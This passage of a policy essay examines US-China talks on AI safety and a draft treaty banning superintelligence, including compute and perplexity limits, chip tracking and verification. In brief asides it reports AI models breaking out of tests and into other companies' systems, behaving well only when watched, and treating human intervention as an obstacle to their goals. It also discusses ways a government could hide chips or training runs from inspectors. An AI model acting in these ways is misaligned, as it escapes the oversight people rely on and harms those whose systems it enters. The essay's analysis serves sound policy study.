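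Kaplan's stronger argument is that a ban could forfeit AI's benefits. He expects AI to prevent most road deaths and speed up medical research, and he fears that a ban would have to stop all advanced AI development because nobody can tell which projects lead to superintelligence. But he also credits his Stanford colleagues' recent progress to the current early wave of AI systems, not to superintelligence. If so, a ban that left existing systems on the market would preserve many of the benefits he wants to protect.

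## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

An AI taboo would need the support of both the United States and China. Their presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, but by early December the two governments had not announced any signed text on it. Both governments have confirmed three points of agreement since 2024, and American officials alone have reported three more.

| Point of agreement | American account | Chinese account |
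|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| A regular dialogue on AI (Washington, September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents (Washington, September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" (Washington, September 2026) | Yes | No mention |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Trump, in an interview | No mention |
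| Human involvement in major military action (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in an interview | No mention |

### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. Neither leader gave up anything he wanted, since few presidents would let a machine make that decision. The statement also extended the existing nuclear taboo, which is easier than starting a new one.

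Under the agreement, a country could reserve the final order for a person and still let AI interpret radar data and draw up the list of options. The two sides did not agree on a way to verify compliance, and Biden left office two months later.

A year before Lima, both governments had joined more than two dozen others in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first global summit on AI safety, held in Britain. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through misuse or because developers failed to control them. This is probably the closest the two governments have come to jointly stating a fear of losing control of AI, but the declaration did not commit anyone to stop building such models.

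### The Washington summit

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026). Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue.

In September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). It was the first under Trump, but Biden's officials had held one with China in Geneva in 2024.

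On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added (the Justice Department). A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had either misread Xi's position or misstated it for convenience. Beijing could not have learned from his post that anyone in Washington was afraid of AI.

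The results were modest. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) both announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The ministry added that the two countries' militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

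The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline, which was also cheap and left neither side at a disadvantage. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's network during a test, as models have broken into other companies' systems, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the break-in was an accident, not an attack. Over time, such messages might also show each government that the other had trouble controlling its AI. But Kennedy and Khrushchev set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. Trump and Xi had no comparable experience, and a government might prefer to hide an incident that revealed what its models could do.

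CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who saw no major breakthrough at the summit but valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult. These views are compatible, because the summit made an accidental conflict over AI a little less likely but gave neither side a reason to slow down.

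Asia Times (2026) reported that before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Anyone in Beijing who believes this will take American warnings about AI as a sign that the United States fears losing the race, which would be a reason for China to speed up.

### What "Super Intelligence" means in Washington

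The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, but the Chinese ministry called it "AI" throughout its list of results. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 29 September he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use the new term. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

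American officials use "Super Intelligence", or SI, for everything from a chatbot to a military drone. The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue could therefore discuss only fraud and deepfakes, and not AI that greatly exceeds human ability. Any future agreement with the term in its title could also leave out such AI.

The new name could also make a taboo harder to establish because it blurs the line between superintelligence and ordinary AI. Dulles tried to blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons in a similar way, though Trump apparently isn't doing so on purpose. Campaigners want people to recoil from superintelligence, but the US government now uses almost the same word for a technology it wants Americans to buy and to lead the world in.

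AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on the day of the executive order. Its commitments are voluntary, and China is not a party to it. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These measures could indirectly help with an international agreement, because a government has to know what its own companies are doing before it can promise a rival anything about them. But confirming that a company follows its own procedures does not require it to stop building anything.

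### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" for AI. He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Trump Announces Agreement with Xi on AI Safety Measures* (2026) reports that the next day Trump described an agreement to work out joint safety measures. That sounds like a plan to negotiate guardrails that do not yet exist.

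Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the same interview, described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. These are different rules, because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but one strike is hardly a major military action. Bessent also did not explain what counts as involvement, which could include an officer approving hundreds of AI recommendations an hour.

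The official Chinese account is even vaguer. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua republished by Guangming Online, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Xinhua did not mention guardrails or a rule on military action.

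Bessent may still be right. Chinese officials may think that "human control" covers the military rule, or they may want to settle the wording first. But Beijing confirmed the 2024 nuclear understanding in its own summary, so it has been willing to publish such commitments. Until it confirms this one, Bessent's account is evidence only of what Washington thinks Beijing said. If he is right, the agreement would widen the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to all major military operations and show that it had survived a change of American president.

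### Racing and chip controls

Trump told reporters in Ireland in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development. The same month, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. After the Washington summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

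New American restrictions on AI chips took effect the same day. The Commerce Department had announced them three days earlier to close a gap in its controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips had been renting them from data centres abroad, and such data centres now need a licence to supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

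Xi had gone to Washington in September hoping for looser chip controls. To Beijing, the American position in November may have looked rather like the Baruch Plan, because the United States was talking about common safety while trying to stay ahead. Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that the controls could also backfire if they keep China only slightly behind.

Rivals can still reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their 1972 treaty on missile defences. But that treaty limited both countries, whereas the chip rule slows only China. An American president could offer to relax the rule in return for Chinese limits on AI development. So far Trump has tightened it and has not publicly asked for such limits.

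### What Chinese writers say about the danger

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published an article warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Observers disagree about whether the article signals official policy. The Party's Central Committee publishes the journal, so its editors probably did not print the warning carelessly. But *Qiushi* carries scholars' essays as well as leaders' speeches, and an essay does not bind the government. The article at least suggests that people in China can now discuss this danger in a very prominent publication. If Xi or the State Council, China's cabinet, repeated the warning, that would be much stronger evidence of policy.

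In June, Yang Jianlei had taken nearly the opposite line in a sister journal, Red Flag Manuscripts. Yang's *The Stronger AI Gets, What Do We Need More* (2026) described AI as a tool of production with no will of its own. Yang thought that popular confusion about AI, including panic over machines replacing people, could lead to strategic misjudgement, and urged China to seize the opportunity.

Several other Chinese writers take loss of control seriously. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for his role in building China's internet censorship system, gave a speech whose arguments resembled those of American safety researchers. He argued that an AI can be dangerous without being conscious, because if it gives its goal more weight than its constraints, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle. He added that training that rewards only results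 makes this more likely. In Guangming Online's *How to Draw Boundaries for AI Agents* (2026), he proposes letting an AI plan, improve itself, use resources and call on software tools, but not rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own upgrades, expand in a self-sustaining loop or widen its own permissions.

Fan Yaolin, who works at a research centre under China's industry ministry, rejects building artificial general intelligence first and adding safeguards later. In *What Kind of AGI Do We Need* (2026), Fan warns that models may behave well only because they can tell someone is watching. But Fan thinks people who call for a pause are arguing about the wrong thing, and wants AI that humans can trace, constrain and correct. This is close to the norm the American companies are promoting, under which a careful developer may go ahead.

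A third view treats the fear as a Western problem. In *The Ones to Fear Are Those Holding "Deadly Weapons"*, a commentary in the *Beijing Youth Daily*, Yu (2026) acknowledges that AI models have broken out of tests but blames the companies behind them. Yu argues that Chinese people worry less because their state would correct any force that threatened the public good. A reader who accepts this argument could conclude that superintelligence would be safe in Chinese hands.

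Xi's own words fit more than one of these positions. Guangming Daily's *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2026) reports that in July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he asked how humans should live with machines once they "begin to think". His usual phrase, "human control", could mean that nobody should build an AI that might escape, that an AI's builder should keep it obedient, or that the state should keep its companies obedient. American officials could use the new dialogue to ask which he means.

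### Which prohibition has advanced furthest

Of the four possible prohibitions, a ban on letting AI decide on major military action has advanced the furthest. Both governments have endorsed it for nuclear weapons, and one of them says they have agreed to extend it. Bessent gave the reason for this progress when he said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Each side can accept the ban and keep competing on AI, so it does almost nothing to prevent loss of control.

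Neither government has publicly accepted a ban on AI that improves itself without human direction. Fang's second limit would come close by requiring humans to approve each upgrade, but he speaks only for himself. In the United States, the nearest equivalents are companies' voluntary commitments and proposals for pacing AI development.

Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly supported a ban on building superintelligence. Trump has rejected much weaker rules. Xi talks about managing AI and sharing it widely, but has not publicly suggested that anyone refrain from building its most powerful forms.

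A ban on using superintelligence to subdue other states has not advanced either. Trump and Xi have endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which might one day include a promise not to use AI to disarm each other. Neither leader has said it would, and Trump's remark about winning suggests it would not.

Washington and Beijing therefore fall short of mutual understanding. Each knows the other is willing to talk about AI risks, but neither has good evidence that the other's leader believes superintelligence could escape everyone's control, or that this leader would give up an advantage to prevent it.

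### Where other powers stand

China has sought support outside the West. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member, put human control first but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". India made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that expect AI to make them richer may resist a ban that leaves the best systems in American and Chinese hands.

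The United States has asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the group's summit in Miami in mid-December.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Russia, which has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, did not join. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump spoke of three-way talks with Xi and Vladimir Putin. Russia is not among the leading developers of AI, so a ban on building superintelligence could probably begin without it. But a rule against automated nuclear launch could not work well unless Russia joined, because the main precedent for such a system is the Soviet "dead hand".

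## What a treaty against building superintelligence would contain

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about AI, published the fullest draft so far of a treaty against building superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it, and it would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. Each of its fifteen articles has a commentary, usually on older agreements with similar provisions. They point out that a precedent shows governments can agree to a clause, not that the clause will work.

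| Clause | What it would require | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ban | No party builds superintelligence or lets anyone in its territory build it | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
| Training limits | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, and joint approval for runs above 10²² | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) |
| Chip sites | No more than 16 top-end AI chips together outside monitored sites | START I (1991), under which each side disclosed where its strategic weapons were |
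| Chip production | Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory onwards | INF Treaty (1987), which let inspectors watch former missile factories |
| Research limits | No work on stronger general-purpose AI or more efficient AI chips | No treaty; the nearest model is the US Atomic Energy Act (1946) |
| Executive council | The United States and China decide jointly | Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
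| Non-parties | No AI chips, and sabotage or attack as a last resort | Nuclear export controls; no treaty precedent for the attacks |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice and surrender of AI chips | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with three months' notice and no surrender |

### Where the draft puts the line

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so if anyone trains an AI above the agreed limits without permission, the other parties will presume that the aim was superintelligence. This presumption gives the numerical limits some moral weight, because a government that exceeded them would stand accused of trying to build something that could kill everyone.

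The limits would apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the treaty. Many of these models are already free to download, so governments couldn't stop people from using them, but they could try to stop anyone from making them much stronger.

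Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much compute is used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training. Developers do know roughly how much compute a training run will take. A numerical cap also spares governments arguments about what a vaguer word like "large" means. The 1974 test ban treaty, for example, capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons.

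The upper limit is deliberately low. It would have outlawed training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. START I and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what the parties already had, which required them to scrap warheads and battleships.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists own that many. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone cheating with that many unregistered chips could therefore complete a small training run, but a forbidden one would be impractical. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to place them in declared sites, but they could keep the chips and continue using them for permitted work.

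### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

A fixed limit on compute permits more capable models every year, because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit. At that rate of progress, a developer could legally train a model to match it after about 15 months, with the inspectors' approval. After five and a half years, training such a model would take only 10²² FLOP, and anyone with sixteen unregistered chips could do it in a week.

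A single discovery could make that happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. METR estimates that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic has doubled, though this estimate covers more than algorithms. If algorithms alone improved twice as fast, an equivalent of R1 would become legal in under eight months.

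The draft deals with this by letting officials lower the limits and by restricting research. It would forbid or closely supervise work on stronger general-purpose AI, on training methods that spread a run across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the forbidden parts. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't make AI more capable in general. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that without these restrictions, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous and governments would have to monitor them, which would be more intrusive than watching several thousand specialists.

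This is now the most outdated part of the draft. It allows existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence. AI agents now help to build AI, so banning people from doing the research would achieve little if they could use an existing model to do it instead. A treaty signed today would probably also have to control what existing models are used for, which Scher and colleagues concede would require more invasive measures.

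### Two governments in charge

An executive council would run the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. Other countries could join if both agreed. The council would appoint the head of a technical body, who could change the limits immediately in an emergency. These changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. The council is modeled on the IAEA's board, which has 35 members.

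This treaty would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the two strongest states would accept the same limits as everyone else. But only those two could amend it, and their amendments would bind all the other parties. Countries that share Pakistan's worry about being denied technology would have good reason to object.

The council would also be weakest in the most important case, a dispute between the United States and China. Its decisions require consensus, so if China accused the United States of cheating, the United States could block both an inspection and a finding against itself. China would then have to rely on its own spies and means of pressure, much as it would without a treaty. Giving other states a vote on such disputes would help, but neither the United States nor China is likely to want that.

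### Countries that stay out or leave

Members could buy AI chips with few restrictions, while countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy them or the machines that make them. This resembles the bargain over nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Restricting sales this way could work because few companies make the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips.

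If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort they could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. Members would promise not to treat a measured attack of this kind as aggression.

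This is a more orderly version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The attackers would obey the same limits they were enforcing, which should make an attack look more legitimate, and inspections would give them better evidence. But a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to accept air strikes. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but Iran and Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas Russia could. Even a member might dispute that an attack on its territory was "measured", and the council would review the attack only afterward.

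The withdrawal clause copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty's almost word for word. A state may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. But it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the other parties could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues have in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme. Their rule would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. They mention an alternative in which each of the two countries installs switches that could permanently shut down the other's chips. That would make leaving much less attractive, but it would also let each government cripple the other's economy.

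### Limits based on perplexity

A compute limit weakens over time because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the capability that results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure closer to the result. Perplexity is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain as someone choosing between three equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

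The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on a private set of computer code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, by which point models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not pass it until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then agree on the next limit.

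Better algorithms for this kind of training would weaken a limit on compute but not a limit on perplexity, because they reduce the loss just as larger runs do. A perplexity limit might also take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 per year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 per year before then. At the recent rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, instead of the nearly three years it would have taken at the earlier rate.

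In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company that loss is useful for research but misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers. By Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

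OpenAI's record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress over that period. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated from 19 downloadable models that those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best downloadable models did overall, so a cap would at most have halved the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that this applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap made them put all their effort into the later stages.

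Cheating might also be easy. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, which would put it within any limit. Scores are hard to compare even when nobody cheats. Each company tests its models on its own code, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments than OpenAI's. Each fragment is then easier to predict, which makes Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. Ivanov corrected for this, but outsiders would need access to the models to do the same.

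Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, so their compute limit covers that stage, which perplexity misses. Better pretraining algorithms can lower perplexity without using more compute, so a compute limit would miss them. A treaty could use both measures, and Pachocki himself speaks of "perplexity and other measurements". Neither would capture the gains from giving a finished model more time to think about each question.

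The larger difference is that OpenAI's limits are part of a careful schedule for building superintelligence, whereas Scher and colleagues want nobody to build it until they are convinced that it is safe. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the plan as requiring safeguards to be in place before each step up.

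### Agreements that ask for less

Scher and colleagues propose that governments work towards their treaty in stages. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, which might include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is part of the second stage, but had not made the joint declaration.

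Advance warning of training runs is attractive because it doesn't prohibit anything. It could prevent a government from mistaking a rival's new data centre for a secret attempt to build superintelligence. But it could also reveal that the two sides are almost level, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals who know this take less care over safety. Warnings would be safer as a step towards limits than as a substitute for them.

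A treaty could also slow development without stopping it. In July, AI company employees including Amodei and Pachocki petitioned the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a slowdown deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They also think the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", for instance through tighter trade restrictions, to persuade China to make a mutual deal.

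A treaty could limit how fast AI advances or how capable it becomes, and the choice affects whether China stays in second place. If both countries promise to advance at half their present speed, the United States keeps its lead in capability. If they accept the same ceiling on capability instead, China can keep advancing until it reaches the ceiling and catches up. A ceiling is therefore the version China could accept, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

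In the worked example on racing, the trade threat would act like the stigma t by making racing less attractive. But it would apply only to China, so China would need some other reason to believe that the United States would keep its side of the deal. The threat would also have to be conditional, unlike the chip rule of November 2026, because a government that expects restrictions whatever it does has no reason to change its behavior.

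### What the ban would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would forgo the benefits that more capable AI could have brought. People could still use existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But any new general-purpose model would have to be trained with less compute than DeepSeek-V3, so the public would mostly rely on ageing models with modest updates. The loss would grow every year, while the fear that led to the treaty would probably fade.

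The United States would also give up the lead that Scott Bessent wants its laboratories to keep. If the treaty held, that lead would matter much less, because neither country would be building superintelligence. If the treaty collapsed after ten years, the United States might have to restart the race without a lead.

Governments could abuse some of the powers the treaty gives them, such as concentrating chips in a few places and tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a strong argument if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, governments would hold these powers long before they were needed.

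The rules on research would also face legal trouble. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech. The draft goes further than secrecy by forbidding certain research. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

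Others might find the draft too lenient because it lets countries keep their AI chips, so a government that broke the treaty could quickly start a forbidden training run. If everyone destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries far more time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose to preserve the benefits of existing AI and rely on inspections, though they admit they may not have found the best balance.

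### Whether the taboo has to come first

The taboo on using nuclear weapons came before most of the treaties that support it, but the stigma against acquiring them seems to have developed after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When France tested its first bomb in 1960, President Charles de Gaulle responded with "Hurrah for France!" When India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, the UN Security Council condemned them both. Other things had changed by then, but the treaty had given governments a shared rule to appeal to, even against countries that had never signed it. A ban on superintelligence would also prohibit acquiring something, so the stigma against acquiring nuclear weapons is a more relevant precedent than the taboo on using them.

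Scher and colleagues expect the law to have a similar effect on researchers. Most researchers want respectable, legal jobs, so a ban could make the forbidden work unacceptable in their profession. Scientists can also restrict their work before a law requires it. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. But those guidelines let most of the research continue, whereas a ban on superintelligence would end the work that the leading AI companies most want to do.

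A treaty also requires less agreement about the danger than an informal norm does. In the worked example, two governments that see only a 10% chance of catastrophe would both race to build superintelligence, yet an enforced treaty would leave both better off. They would have reason to sign it even if neither saw building superintelligence as shameful. But each would still gain if it got away with cheating, so the treaty would then depend entirely on inspections and penalties. Any stigma would reduce the amount of cheating these have to prevent.

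A taboo would matter most after a change of government. The INF Treaty of 1987 had no end date and thorough inspections, and both sides destroyed the missiles it banned. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer respect the treaty's limits either. A ban on superintelligence could end the same way unless enough officials and engineers believed that building it was wrong.

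## How compliance would be checked

In a trust dilemma, a government will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back too. Verification can supply that confidence even if the two sides distrust each other. It also helps sustain a norm, because people can't condemn a project they don't know about.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey possible verification methods. They assume that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They aim to make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long as it otherwise would. They also estimate how long it would take to get each method ready.

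| Method | What it can show | Time to get ready |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Where the declared chips are | Under a year |
| Satellite images | Large data centres and power plants being built | Under a year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the declared chips are still there | Under a year |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | 2 to 4 years |
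| Slow data links between groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently train a large model together | Under a year |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the chips did what their owner said | 1 to 5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and hidden violations | Under a year |

The methods that could be ready soonest mostly require governments to let foreigners into their data centres. More advanced technology would reduce the need for access, but it takes years to develop.

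### Finding existing chips

Governments would start by declaring their AI chips, and inspectors would count them. Finding undeclared chips is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

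Satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and a load of 100 kilowatts looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses.

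These small sites matter because the draft treaty's limits are low. At the efficiency the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s would reach its upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, and the hundred H100s in the container would reach it in about four months. Some other proposals forbid only runs above 10²⁷ operations, a limit that 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach. A looser limit is far easier to check, but it allows much more powerful AI.

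Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government trying to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their estimate of what satellites can find comes from one public study, so intelligence agencies may do better. Agencies could also intercept communications or recruit someone who works at the site.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it through packaging and shipping to a monitored data centre. They could also monitor the three companies that make the high-speed memory these chips need. If no new chips escaped, governments would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began, and anyone hiding chips could not replace them or add more.

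Tracking would miss chips sold before the treaty, and thieves might steal others in transit. Servers around the world could help locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies, since the delay shows roughly how far away it is. But each chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could make another chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to prevent this.

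Enforcing export controls could provide practice for verifying a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes requiring buyers to return particular chips at short notice, which they can't do if they have smuggled them elsewhere. The United States could test such methods now, but Chinese officials may be wary of a treaty whose inspectors gained their experience enforcing American restrictions.

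### Telling training from other work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a large model and answering users' questions both use basic arithmetic, but they differ in how much the chips communicate. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. To answer questions, a small group of chips can work alone and send out only text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups, without needing to see any code. These limits would interfere with some legal uses, such as generating video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat them.

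Re-running gives more detailed evidence. The owner keeps a record of all work, and inspectors repeat small samples of it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the results. Nobody has built such a data centre. The owner also has to show that the verified work leaves too little spare chip time for a forbidden run. This is hard because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. An owner might report a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips could have done 50% more.

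Inspectors could also measure power use inside the building, but a cheat could disguise training as ordinary use by making it perhaps 20% slower. If no other check worked, the owner could switch the chips off, which would be easy to verify but expensive.

### Inspections and informants

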